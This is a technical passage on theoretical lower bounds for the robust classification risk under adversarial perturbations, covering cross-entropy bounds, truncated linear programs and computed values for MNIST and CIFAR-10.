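On finite data, the barycentre problem has the same value as the linear program. Given a solution z of the dual program, putting mass z_e at the chosen point of each hyperedge gives a measure λ that dominates the attacked classes. For the converse, start with any λ that dominates the attacked classes. At each input x′, lay out the mass that the attack moves there from each class along an interval of length λ(x′), one example after another. The mass fits because λ dominates every class. Each position then corresponds to at most one example per class, and these examples can all reach x′, so they form a hyperedge. Let z_e be the total length, over all inputs x′, of the positions corresponding to e. These values cover all the examples and sum to at most the total mass of λ.

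García Trillos and colleagues then turn the barycentre problem into a multimarginal transport problem. A multimarginal plan is a joint distribution with more than two prescribed marginals, here as many as there are classes. This works because the attacker can treat groups of at most K examples separately.

One way to write such a problem is with an isolated point ∅, as for two classes of unequal frequency. The marginal for class i is μ_i plus enough mass at ∅ to make the total 1. A plan distributes mass over K-tuples whose entries are each either an example of the corresponding class or ∅. A tuple has cost 0 if every entry is ∅, 1 if the attacker can move all the examples in it to a common point, and infinity otherwise. The lowest expected cost is 1 − R*. In the triangle at a budget of 0.55, the best plan puts mass 1/6 on each of (u, v, ∅), (u, ∅, w) and (∅, v, w), and the remaining 1/2 on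 (∅, ∅, ∅), for an expected cost of 1/2. The mass of each tuple is the z_e of the corresponding hyperedge. The plan must cover every example exactly, while the linear program also allows excess coverage, but their optimal values are equal because removing an example from a hyperedge leaves another hyperedge.

### Why an error bound says little about cross-entropy

Networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy −log h_y(x′), where h_y(x′) is the probability given to the correct class and log is the natural logarithm. A bound on the error rate implies a bound on this loss. Because −log is convex, the average of −log q_v is at least −log of the average q_v. The average q_v is at most 1 − R*, so the cross-entropy under attack is at least −log(1 − R*). This bound can be far too low, because it does not depend on how the conflicts are arranged.

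Suppose there are four equally likely examples, and one from class A conflicts with each of the three from class B. A classifier need only get the A example wrong, so R* = 1/4. If only one pair conflicts, R* is also 1/4. The bound derived from R* is 0.29 in both cases, but the lowest cross-entropy a classifier can reach is 0.56 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

The classifiers that minimise the error rate and cross-entropy also differ. A hard classifier with the minimum error rate gives the sacrificed example's true label a probability of 0, so its cross-entropy is infinite. To minimise cross-entropy in the first case, a classifier must give class A a probability of 1/4 wherever the A example conflicts with a B example, even though A is never the more probable label there.

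### The same constraints with a logarithm

The constraints of the linear program describe which q a classifier can achieve, and they do not depend on the loss. For any loss that decreases as the probability of the correct class rises, one can keep the constraints and change only the objective. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, do this for two classes and finitely many examples:

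lowest cross-entropy = min of −Σ p_v log q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 for every v and Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1 for every hyperedge e

This is a convex program, and its value never exceeds log 2, since a classifier can always give each class a probability of 1/2. The value is the graph entropy of the conflict graph, a quantity from information theory that János Körner introduced in 1973 as the answer to a coding problem.

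Bhagoji and colleagues prove that a feasible q is optimal if there are non-negative amounts z_e that add up to 1 and satisfy

q_v × (sum of z_e over all hyperedges e containing v) = p_v for every example v

These amounts again describe an attack, in which the attacker moves a mass of q_v z_e from each member v of e to the shared point of e. Wherever z_e is positive, the q_v in e sum to 1, so z_e is the total mass that arrives there and q_v is the share that comes from v. On the attacked data, the optimal classifier's probabilities therefore equal the true class frequencies at each input. In the example with one A and three Bs, the attacker splits the A example evenly among three points, each of which also receives one B example. A then makes up 1/12 ÷ (1/12 + 1/4) = 1/4 of the mass at each point.

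For the two equally likely Gaussian classes solved earlier, the attacker's optimal shift z is the same for cross-entropy as for the error rate, and the optimal classifier gives class A the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−wᵀx)), with w = 2Σ⁻¹(μ − z)

In the example with a hundred weak features, R* is 15.9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The lowest cross-entropy is 0.36, while the bound derived from R* is only 0.17.

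### More classes and a family of losses

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends the result to any number of classes and to continuous distributions. For cross-entropy and an attacker with a fixed budget, the program has the same form, with a potential ψ_i(x) in place of q_v:

lowest cross-entropy = inf of −Σ_i ∫ log ψ_i(x) dμ_i(x), subject to Σ ψ_i(x_i) ≤ 1 whenever the attacker can bring the examples x_i to a common point

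In the triangle, symmetry gives q = 1/2 for each example when the examples conflict only in pairs, and q = 1/3 when all three conflict at once. The lowest cross-entropy is therefore log 2 in the first case and log 3 in the second. With three classes, the lowest cross-entropy can never exceed log 3, because a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 1/3 has that loss on any data.

The barycentre problem also has a version for cross-entropy. It replaces the requirement that λ dominate every attacked class with a penalty, the relative entropy of each μ̃_i with respect to λ. For a fixed attack, the best λ at each input is the sum of the class masses rather than the largest of them, and the value is the conditional entropy of the label given the attacked input. To raise the cross-entropy, an attacker therefore tries to leave as much uncertainty about the label as possible, rather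 than reducing the share of the most common class at each input, as they would to raise the error rate.

The same paper links the two losses through a family with a parameter α ≥ 0. If t is the probability given to the correct class, the loss is

ℓ_α(t) = (1 − t^(1−α)) / (1 − α) for α ≠ 1, and −log t for α = 1

At α = 0 this is 1 − t, the 0-1 loss for soft classifiers. The program's constraints are the same for every α. The table gives the lowest loss for the triangle and for the example with one A and three Bs, and the optimal q for the A example.

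| α | Loss ℓ_α(t) | Triangle, conflicts in pairs | Triangle, all three in conflict | One A against three Bs | q of the A example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − t | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2(1 − √t) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −log t | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/t − 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

Economists use the negatives of these functions as utilities, and optimisation researchers call the program α-fair packing. One can think of q_v as the income of example v, with each conflict limiting the total income of its members. At α = 0 only the total matters, so the best allocation may leave one example with nothing. As α grows, low incomes count for more, and the A example receives a larger share.

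The losses increase with α, so a lower bound computed for a small α also holds for a larger one. A bound for α between 0 and 1 is therefore a valid bound on cross-entropy (α = 1), and it is at least as high as the bound from the 0-1 loss. This is useful when a solver fails to converge at α = 1.

One can again construct an optimal classifier from the potentials. For cross-entropy and a fixed budget, let m_i(x′) be the largest ψ_i(x) among the class i examples that the attacker can move to x′, or 0 if there are none. At every x′ that some example can reach, the classifier is

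f_i(x′) = m_i(x′) / Σ_j m_j(x′)

The 0-1 version uses the same maxima but allows any assignment of the leftover probability, whereas this version divides it in proportion. For other values of α, normalising shifts the argument of the inverse α-logarithm instead of dividing. The general theorem covers any non-negative convex loss for which some single probability vector gives a finite loss for every class. One example is the quadratic loss, the squared distance between the vector of class probabilities and the correct answer.

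### When a low loss under attack means a low robust error

With three classes, too, a classifier that nearly minimises cross-entropy under attack may have a high robust error if it predicts its most probable label. In the triangle at a budget of 0.55, suppose a classifier gives u's class a probability of 1/2 + δ and v's class 1/2 − δ at every point the attacker can reach from both u and v. It favours v's class over w's, and w's over u's, in the same way. Its cross-entropy under attack is −log(1/2 − δ), which approaches the minimum of log 2 as δ shrinks. But the attacker can move each example to a point where a wrong class is slightly more probable than the true one, so the robust error is 100%, while the best hard classifier has 67%. If the classifier instead draws its label at random from its probabilities, its error is 1/2 + δ, close to the optimum for soft classifiers.

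For two classes, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) characterise the losses that avoid this problem in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Let φ be a decreasing loss of the score s, as in the previous section, but not necessarily convex. Minimising φ under attack also drives the robust error to R* on every distribution if and only if the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is below φ(0) for some s. No convex loss satisfies this condition, including cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss of the score. A ramp that falls from 1 at s = 0 to 0 at s = 1 and is constant elsewhere satisfies it, because the average at s = 1 is 1/2 while φ(0) = 1. The ramp is harder to minimise because it is flat wherever the classifier is wrong. A convex loss can still drive the robust error to R* on particular distributions, by Frank's uniqueness theorem in the previous section.

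## Bounds computed on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other image sets

The empirical distribution of a dataset puts equal mass on each image, and its optimal robust risk R* depends only on which images are in conflict. Researchers have computed or bounded R* mainly for MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each of which has ten classes. Computing R* exactly is fast for two classes but usually infeasible for all ten. The upper and lower bounds for ten classes are nearly equal at small perturbation budgets.

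### Matching the images of two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from class 3 and 2,000 from class 7 of each dataset. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They first computed all 4 million distances between images of one class and images of the other. They then replaced each distance with a transport cost of 1 if it exceeded 2ε and 0 otherwise. Finally, they used an assignment routine from SciPy, a Python library, to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. If M pairs in that pairing have cost 0, then R* = M/4,000.

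The distances do not depend on the budget, so computing R* at another budget requires repeating only the last two steps. The running time of a standard assignment algorithm grows at most as the cube of the number of images per class, which is manageable for a few thousand images.

As the budget grows, R* stays at 0 until 2ε reaches the distance between the closest two images of different classes. It reaches 1/2 when every image has a partner within 2ε. For an ℓ2 attacker, Bhagoji and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 needs a much larger budget to reach 1/2 than MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and concluded that its classes are better separated. This may seem surprising, because CIFAR-10 is the hardest of the three to classify. Dai and colleagues measured the average ℓ2 distance from an image of each class to the nearest image of any other class:

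| MNIST class | Distance | CIFAR-10 class | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| digit 0 | 7.07 | aeroplane | 8.96 |
| digit 1 | 4.33 | car | 10.84 |
| digit 2 | 6.94 | bird | 8.48 |
| digit 3 | 6.29 | cat | 9.93 |
| digit 4 | 5.72 | deer | 8.22 |
| digit 5 | 6.29 | dog | 10.04 |
| digit 6 | 6.42 | frog | 8.72 |
| digit 7 | 5.52 | horse | 10.05 |
| digit 8 | 6.29 | ship | 9.23 |
| digit 9 | 5.15 | lorry | 10.91 |

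An image is in conflict once ε reaches half the distance to its nearest neighbour from another class. When halved, the average distances in the table range from 2.2 to 3.5 for MNIST and from 4.1 to 5.5 for CIFAR-10. With two equally large classes, R* is at most half the share of images in conflict, so it stays small until ε is large enough for many images to have a neighbour from the other class within 2ε.

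Much of the difference between the datasets comes from image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), while an MNIST image has 784. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of values gives a typical difference per value of 0.15 to 0.25 for MNIST and 0.15 to 0.20 for CIFAR-10. By this measure, the classes of CIFAR-10 are no farther apart than those of MNIST.

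The bound also depends on the pair of classes. Bhagoji and colleagues reported similar results for pairs other than 3 and 7, but Dai and colleagues later computed the bound for all 45 pairs and found that only a few have high values. On MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 have much higher bounds than the rest. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the bound is highest for bird–deer and also high for bird–frog and deer–frog. The bound for one pair may therefore not be representative of the whole dataset.

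### Why the ℓ∞ bound is almost always zero

For an ℓ∞ attacker, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the bound on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is almost always 0 until ε = 0.5, where it is 1/2. The value at 0.5 doesn't depend on the data, because an attacker with that budget can turn any image a uniform grey. At smaller budgets, the attacker can change two images into the same image only if none of their pixels differ by more than 2ε. A single pixel that is white ink in one digit and black background in the other puts the images almost 1 apart.

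Photographs have more intermediate values, and on CIFAR-10 the bound becomes positive above ε = 0.2. The closest cat and horse images in the sample are therefore about 0.4 apart, or 102 of the 255 brightness levels. Pydi and Jog found a bound of 0 for cats versus dogs at budgets up to 40/255, so every cat image differs from every dog image by more than 80/255 in at least one value.

The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so two images can conflict only if they are at most 16/255 apart. Every cat image is more than five times that far from every dog image.

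The ℓ2 results extend this conclusion to all ten classes. A perturbation of ℓ∞ size 8/255 has ℓ2 size at most (8/255) × √3,072, or 1.74, so an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can make every change that the ℓ∞ attacker can. Dai and colleagues report a bound of 0 for this ℓ2 attacker on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The ℓ∞ bound at 8/255 must therefore also be 0, to the precision they report.

### What Gaussian noise changes

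Pydi and Jog computed bounds for classes 3 and 5 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They drew 5,000 images at random from each of these classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. They then repeated the computation after replacing every image with a Gaussian distribution centred on it, with covariance σ²I. They did this because, they argued, the true distributions probably have a positive R* at large budgets even where the sample's bound is 0, and because practitioners often add Gaussian noise to training images.

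Their coupling for these mixtures has two stages. It first pairs the original images by the matching procedure, and then couples the two Gaussians in each pair by the "translate and pair in place" method. Let r be the distance between the images in a pair. As long as r is at least 2ε for every pair, this gives

R*(ε) ≥ average of Q((r/2 − ε)/σ) over all pairs

The term is 1/2 for pairs closer than 2ε. The result is a lower bound on the mixture's R*, but it may be smaller than R* because the coupling doesn't account for overlaps between Gaussians from different pairs.

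On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the bound is 0 for the original images and 0.25 for the mixture with σ = σ*, where σ* is half the mean distance between images of the two classes. Much of this increase comes from the noise rather than the attacker. A pair at the mean distance, r = 2σ*, contributes Q(1), or 15.9%, even without an attack.

The noise is also extremely strong. By the distances in the table, cats and dogs are on average about 10 away from the nearest image of another class. The standard deviation σ* of the noise on each brightness value must therefore be at least about 5, although those values only range from 0 to 1.

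Pydi and Jog describe 0.25 as a minimum error for any algorithm, even one trained with this augmentation, but the bound holds only if the test images also contain the noise. For a network trained on noisy images and attacked on the original ones, the lower bound is still 0.

The bound for the mixture could probably be improved. At a budget of 3, no cat image conflicts with a dog image, so every pairing is optimal in the first stage and the procedure does not favour close pairs. The best bound of this form would come from the pairing that maximises the average of Q((r/2 − ε)/σ), which can be found by solving another assignment problem.

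### Why ten classes need approximations

With more than two classes, the exact linear program has a constraint for every hyperedge. A hyperedge contains at most one image from each class, so the number of candidate sets is the product of (1 + number of images) over all classes. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with 5,000 images in each of ten classes, this is about 10³⁷. At small budgets only a tiny fraction of the candidates are hyperedges, but the number of hyperedges grows quickly with the budget.

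The program still gives a valid lower bound on R* whichever hyperedges are omitted, as long as each q_v remains at most 1. The program maximises accuracy, and removing constraints cannot lower the maximum, so one minus the maximum accuracy cannot exceed R*.

Column generation, a standard technique for large linear programs, starts by solving the program with only a few hyperedges. It then looks for a missing hyperedge whose constraint the solution violates, adds it and solves the program again. The bound is valid at every stage and is exact once the solution violates no constraint. Finding a violated constraint can be hard because there are so many candidate hyperedges. Genetic column generation searches for new hyperedges by making small random changes to those that the current solution uses.

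### Truncation to small sets

Truncation is simpler. It drops every hyperedge with more than m members. With m = 2, the program uses only conflicting pairs, and with m = K, the number of classes, it is exact.

Dai and colleagues show that the truncated bound is the exact optimal risk in a game that is easier for the classifier. In this game, the attacker must give the classifier a list of m classes that includes the true one, along with the altered image. If images from three different classes can all be altered into the same image, a list of two classes rules out at least one of the three, so the classifier never has to choose among all of them. The classifier can ignore the list, so its optimal risk with the list is at most R*.

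For m = 2, a matching algorithm can compute the bound even with ten classes. Each of the N images has a left copy and a right copy, and a link joins the left copy of one image to the right copy of another if the two images are in conflict. If the largest matching between left and right copies has M links, the truncated bound is M/(2N). The triangle example has three images and its largest matching has three links, so the bound is 3/6 = 1/2.

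For m = 3 or more, one first has to find the hyperedges. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, build them one size at a time. Since every subset of a hyperedge is a hyperedge, they obtain candidates with k members by merging two hyperedges with k − 1 members that differ in one image. They then test whether the attacker can move all k images to a common point. This test is easy for an ℓ∞ attacker because its neighbourhoods are boxes.

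For an ℓ2 attacker, the test asks whether some ball of radius ε contains all k images. Dai and colleagues answer this from the distances between the images alone. Let D be the k by k matrix of squared distances. If D is invertible, the sphere through all k images, with its centre in the flat subspace they span, has radius r given by

r² = 1 / (2 · 1ᵀD⁻¹1)

where 1 is the vector of ones. For three images at distance 1 from each other, this gives r = 1/√3, the budget at which all three conflict in the triangle example. If the centre lies among the images, as in a triangle with no obtuse angle, this sphere bounds the smallest ball that contains them. Otherwise a smaller ball contains all the images, and fewer of them determine its size. For an obtuse triangle, these are the two ends of the longest side.

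The test therefore works with a small matrix rather than thousands of brightness values. Testing each set takes little computation, but the number of sets can be very large.

### How much truncation loses

A truncated bound cannot exceed 1 − 1/m. A classifier that is right with probability 1/m on every image satisfies all constraints on sets of at most m images, so the program's accuracy is at least 1/m. The bound is therefore at most 1/2 for m = 2, 2/3 for m = 3 and 3/4 for m = 4, and it falls below R* at large budgets, where R* for ten equally likely classes can reach 9/10.

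At smaller budgets, researchers have found almost no loss. Dai and colleagues compared m = 2 with the exact value, m = 3, on three classes of MNIST and three of CIFAR-10, and saw no difference until the risk was above 0.4. The pattern was the same for a second choice of three classes from each dataset. García Trillos and colleagues used 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers. Their curves for m = 2 and m = 3 are nearly identical below a risk of 0.3. This comparison does not include the exact value, which would need sets of up to ten images.

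The number of hyperedges does not reliably predict how much they change the bound. On the full CIFAR-10 training set at an ℓ2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million hyperedges with three members and 10 million with four, and none of them changed the bound. At a budget of 4, there were about a hundred times as many larger hyperedges as pairs, but the larger ones still had no noticeable effect.

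A small group of images can produce many hyperedges. If 30 images from each class were close enough together to share a reachable point, they would form over 3 million hyperedges of three images each. These 300 images would make up only 0.6% of the training set, so even if the larger conflicts lowered the accuracy on each image from 1/2 to 1/10, R* would rise by only 0.24 percentage points.

García Trillos and colleagues give a general limit on the loss. Take an optimal attack for the full problem, and let Z_k be the total amount z_e that it assigns to hyperedges with k members. Truncation at m then lowers the bound by at most

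Σ (k/m − 1) · Z_k, summed over all k > m

The proof replaces each hyperedge of k images with its subsets of m images, spreading the mass evenly over them. Covering every image as before then takes k/m times as much mass. In the triangle at a budget of 0.6, the attack assigns 1/3 to the set of all three images, so truncation at m = 2 lowers the bound by at most (3/2 − 1)/3 = 1/6. The bound does fall by 1/6, from 2/3 to 1/2. On synthetic data with six classes of 20 points each, García Trillos and colleagues found that this limit was close to the actual loss. The limit is less useful for a large image set, because computing it requires finding the optimal attack, which truncation was meant to avoid.

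Another condition for the m = 2 bound to be exact requires only the solution for m = 2. The program for pairs always has an optimal solution in which every q_v is 0, 1/2 or 1. If one member of a hyperedge has the value 1, all the others must be 0, because every two members conflict. This solution can therefore violate the constraint for a larger hyperedge only if at least three of the hyperedge's members have the value 1/2. If no hyperedge has three such members, the bound is exact.

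Dai and colleagues' MNIST solutions are consistent with this. At small budgets, adding sets of three did not change the distribution of the q_v. At larger budgets, many images had values near 1/2, but very few of them belonged to a set of three mutually conflicting images that also shared a reachable point, so the bound hardly changed.

### Combining two-class bounds

Another way to avoid the large program is to solve the two-class problem for every pair of classes, 45 in all for ten classes, and combine the results. Let a_ij be the optimal robust risk when only classes i and j occur. Dai and colleagues prove that

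R*(ε) ≥ max of Σ P(class i) · a_ij · s_ij

where the maximum is over all symmetric tables of non-negative weights s_ij whose rows each sum to 1. The a_ii are 0. The weight s_ij is the probability that an attacker who draws an example of class i tells the classifier that the true class is either i or j. Because the weights are symmetric, this message carries no information about which of the two it is. The classifier then faces an ordinary two-class problem, with some help that it would not have in the original game. The bound is therefore valid. If all classes are equally likely, finding the best weights is an assignment problem with only ten rows and ten columns.

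This bound can be much too low, because the attacker has to choose the second class without looking at the image. Suppose classes A, B and C have two images each, and all six images are equally likely. One image of A conflicts with one of B, the other image of B with one of C, and the other image of C with the other image of A. There are no other conflicts. These three conflicts share no images, so R* is 3/6 = 1/2, and truncation at m = 2 also gives 1/2. Each two-class problem has four images and only one conflict, so every a_ij is 1/4, and the combined bound is also 1/4.

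Dai and colleagues found the combined bound much looser than truncation on the full training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it can be computed at larger budgets, where truncation with m = 3 or 4 takes too long. They solved the pairwise problems with the fast two-class algorithm that Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues published in 2021.

### An upper bound from random selection

A lower bound alone does not show how close it is to R*. To get an upper bound, Dai and colleagues generalise the Caro–Wei theorem, which guarantees that a graph has an independent set of at least a certain size. Some hard classifier is right under attack on every image in such a conflict-free set, so the share of images outside the set is an upper bound on R* for both hard and soft classifiers.

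The proof selects images at random. Give each image v a weight w_v, draw images repeatedly with probabilities proportional to these weights, and keep v if it appears before every image in conflict with it. Two images in conflict can't both be kept. The probability of keeping v is its own weight divided by the total weight of v and the images in conflict with it, so some independent set contains at least this share of the distribution:

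Σ p_v w_v / (w_v + total weight of the images in conflict with v)

For the eight points on a line in the two-class example, equal weights give a share of 13/24, so R* is at most 0.46, compared with the exact value of 0.375. The formula gives the exact value if the weights are 1 on an optimal independent set and 0 elsewhere. Dai and colleagues therefore use the q_v from the solution for m = 2 as weights, which makes the upper bound tight when most of these values are 0 or 1.

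On the full training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, this upper bound is close to the truncated lower bounds at small ℓ2 budgets, so hard and soft classifiers must have nearly the same optimal risk there. The upper bound rises sharply once the budget reaches about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, and beyond these budgets R* could lie in a wide range.

Dai and colleagues measured the running times for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 4, using ten 2.4 GHz processors:

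| Method | Result compared with R* | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation, m = 2 | at or below | 188 seconds |
| Truncation, m = 3 | at or below | 2.9 hours |
| Truncation, m = 4 | at or below | unfinished after 24 hours |
| Combined two-class bounds | at or below | 328 seconds |
| Caro–Wei | at or above | 192 seconds |

The time given for the combined bound is the total for solving the 45 problems one after another, and running them in parallel would shorten it. The Caro–Wei bound takes almost no extra time once the program for m = 2 has been solved. Dai and colleagues suspect that the long running times are partly due to their general-purpose solvers, and suggest developing specialised algorithms.

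### Entropic regularisation

García Trillos and colleagues provide such an algorithm for the attacker's side of the program. It has to assign an amount z_e to every hyperedge so that each image's hyperedges carry exactly its probability, while the total amount is as small as possible. They add an entropy term with a small weight η, which favours spreading mass over many hyperedges. The solution then has the form

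z_e = exp((sum of g_v over the members of e − 1) / η)

with one number g_v for each image. The entropy term thus reduces the problem from one unknown per hyperedge to one per image.

The method is a version of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which is widely used in computational optimal transport. It starts with every g_v at 0 and compares the amount currently assigned to each image with the image's probability p_v. It then picks the class with the largest mismatch and adds η log(p_v / assigned amount) to g_v for every image in that class. This corrects the class exactly but disturbs the others, so the algorithm repeats these steps until the total mismatch is small.

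A rounding step then removes the remaining mismatch. It reduces the z_e of hyperedges that contain an image with too much mass, and assigns any missing mass to images on their own. The result is a possible attack, so its total cannot be below the minimum, and 1 minus this total is a valid lower bound on R*. Without rounding, the value is only approximately a lower bound, although García Trillos and colleagues say the step has almost no effect on the computed risk.

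Their analysis shows that the number of operations needed to come within δ of the truncated optimum is at most proportional to

m² K² · (number of hyperedges) · log(Kn) / δ²

where n is the number of images per class. With ten classes, 100 images in each and m = 3, this worst case is on the order of 100³, while for a standard linear programming solver it is 100⁹. Without truncation, the corresponding figures are 100¹⁰ and 100³⁰. Both methods are much faster than this at small budgets, where hyperedges are few. At larger budgets, García Trillos and colleagues stopped the linear programming solver when it exceeded a time limit.

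Sinkhorn's algorithm is faster than linear programming, but in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the bound it gives on the risk is always lower. Reducing the regularisation parameter η would narrow this difference but can cause numerical problems. Dai and colleagues make the same objection to earlier computations of this type, which approach the true value only as the regularisation is reduced. For a given truncation level, linear programming is therefore preferable whenever it finishes in time.

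### Values for three and ten classes

The following bounds all come from Dai and colleagues and assume an ℓ2 attacker. A dash means they give no number. For the three-class problems, the values for m = 3 are exact.

| Images | Classes | Images per class | m | ε = 1 | ε = 1.52 | ε = 2 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3 | ε = 3.5 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, training | 1, 4, 7 | about 6,300 | 3 | – | – | 0.0045 | 0.0260 | 0.1098 | 0.2587 | – |
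| MNIST, training | 1, 4, 7 | 1,000 | 3 | – | – | 0.0020 | 0.0193 | 0.0877 | 0.2283 | 0.4083 |
| MNIST, test | 1, 4, 7 | about 1,000 | 3 | – | – | 0.0025 | 0.0149 | 0.0773 | 0.2181 | 0.3987 |
| MNIST, training | all ten | about 6,000 | 2 to 4 | – | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, training | aeroplane, bird, ship | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, training | all ten | 5,000 | 2 to 4 | 0 | – | 0 | – | – | – | – |

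On MNIST, the risk for the digits 1, 4 and 7 rises from under 1% to over 25% as the budget increases from 2 to 3.5. The values are higher for the full training set than for 1,000 images per class because a larger sample contains closer pairs.

The value of 0 for all ten MNIST classes at a budget of 2 must have been rounded down. The digits 1, 4 and 7 make up about 31% of the training images, and adding more classes cannot make these three easier to tell apart. The ten-class risk is therefore at least 0.31 times the three-class risk, or about 0.001 at a budget of 2. The same argument gives lower bounds of 0.034 at a budget of 3 and 0.081 at 3.5. The true values are probably higher, since this calculation leaves out the digit 9, which is in the two pairs with the highest bounds.

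Dai and colleagues also applied truncation to the CIFAR-100 training set, which has 100 classes of 500 images each. As with the smaller sets, including more hyperedges did not change the bound.

### Bounds on cross-entropy for images

Truncation also works for cross-entropy, whose program has the same constraints. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* notes that the truncated program still gives a valid lower bound and that existing algorithms for α-fair packing can solve it for a finite dataset. In its numerical experiments, computing the bound directly for cross-entropy gives higher values than deriving it from the 0-1 loss.

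Even without solving the new program, one can often improve on the bound −log(1 − R*). Take an optimal attack that assigns exactly each image's probability. In a hyperedge with k members, the q_v sum to at most 1, so their total cross-entropy is at least k log k. The hyperedge contributes (k − 1)z_e to R* and at least k log k · z_e to the cross-entropy. The ratio of these two contributions is smallest for pairs, where it is 2 log 2, so

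lowest cross-entropy ≥ 2 log 2 · R*, or about 1.39 R*

This is higher than −log(1 − R*) whenever R* is between 0 and 1/2, and it remains valid if a truncated bound replaces R*.

For the digits 1, 4 and 7, with 1,000 training images each, the computed lower bound on any classifier's cross-entropy under attack is 0.12 at a budget of 3 and 0.57 at a budget of 4. The corresponding values of −log(1 − R*) are 0.09 and 0.52. A classifier that gives each class a probability of 1/3 has a cross-entropy of 1.10.

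## From a sample of images to the whole distribution

A bound computed from a dataset is exact for that dataset's empirical distribution, so Bhagoji and colleagues refer to bounds on the training loss in their 2021 paper on cross-entropy. But a classifier in use receives new images from the population P that the dataset came from, and the optimal robust risk for that population, R*(P), may be higher.

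### Why the sample value is too low on average

Let P_n be the empirical distribution of n independent examples from P, and fix the budget and any classifier h. No classifier does better on the sample than the one that is optimal for it, so R*(P_n) is at most the average loss of h on the sample under attack. The expected value of that average is the robust risk of h on P. Taking expectations and choosing h as close to optimal for P as one likes gives

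E[R*(P_n)] ≤ R*(P)

This holds for every attack, loss and number of classes. The expected sample value also never falls as n grows, because the optimum on n + 1 examples is at least the average of the optima on the n + 1 subsets that each leave out one example.

A single sample can give a value above R*(P) by chance, but rarely by much. With the 0-1 loss, the average loss of h consists of n independent terms between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average strays from its expectation, gives with 95% confidence

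R*(P) ≥ R*(P_n) − √(ln 20 / 2n)

For the roughly 18,900 MNIST training images of the digits 1, 4 and 7, the correction is only 0.009. If the images are independent draws from the population, the sample value of 0.2587 at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 implies a population optimum of at least 0.249.

A sample value of zero, by contrast, does not constrain R*(P). For example, at budget zero, the sample value is zero whenever no image in the sample appears in two classes, however large the Bayes error is.

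### Two classes in a thousand dimensions

A positive budget does not necessarily help. Suppose two equally likely Gaussian classes in 1,000 dimensions have identity covariance and means μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 can shift both means to the origin, making the classes identical, so R* is 50%.

The squared distance between two examples of opposite classes has mean 2,016 and standard deviation 90, so the distance is about 45, give or take 1. A conflict requires a distance of at most 4. The probability that a given pair is in conflict is about 10⁻⁸³⁶, so a sample would need roughly 10⁴¹⁸ examples per class before a conflict became likely. With 5,000 per class, the closest pair is about 40 apart. The sample value therefore stays at zero up to a budget of nearly 20, ten times the budget at which no classifier can beat guessing.

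The attack makes the two distributions identical without making any two sampled points coincide. Nearly all of the distance between examples comes from the 999 directions perpendicular to μ, which carry no information about the class. Deleting those coordinates leaves R* at 50% but raises the value for a sample of 5,000 per class from 0 to about 49%.

The full sample is also enough to find R* if the classes are known to be Gaussian. With 10,000 examples in total, the estimated mean has a length of about 2.02, and the Gaussian formula then gives 49%. Matching cannot do this because it uses only the distances between sampled points.

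The example shows that the sample value can be zero even when R* is large, so the zero for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not establish that a perfect robust classifier exists for new photographs. The example also gives no reason to think that R* is large for them. Image classes are not round Gaussian clouds, and *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, cites evidence that real data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. If images vary in few directions, a dataset of realistic size may contain close neighbours for most of them, as in the version of the example with the 999 coordinates deleted.

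Computing the value at different sample sizes provides a partial check. For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it rises from 0.019 with 1,000 images per class to 0.026 with about 6,300, so it had not levelled off at 1,000. The check doesn't help when the value stays at zero, since the value in the Gaussian example would also stay at zero at every feasible sample size.

### The cost of learning the means

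R*(P) assumes that the classifier's designer knows P. A learner with n examples may be unable to achieve this risk, and Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the lowest risk such a learner can achieve for Gaussian classes. The class means are again μ and −μ, and the noise has identity covariance. Each coordinate of μ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. The learner knows this distribution but not μ, and sees n examples with labels y = ±1.

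The learner's best estimate is μ̂, the sum of all y_i x_i divided by m + n. As far as the learner can tell, the next example comes from one of two Gaussians centred at μ̂ and −μ̂. This is the two-class problem already solved, with μ̂ in place of μ, so the minimum robust risk is Q(α*), where α* is the length of what remains of μ̂ after the attacker has erased as much of it as possible. Averaging over training sets gives the theorem:

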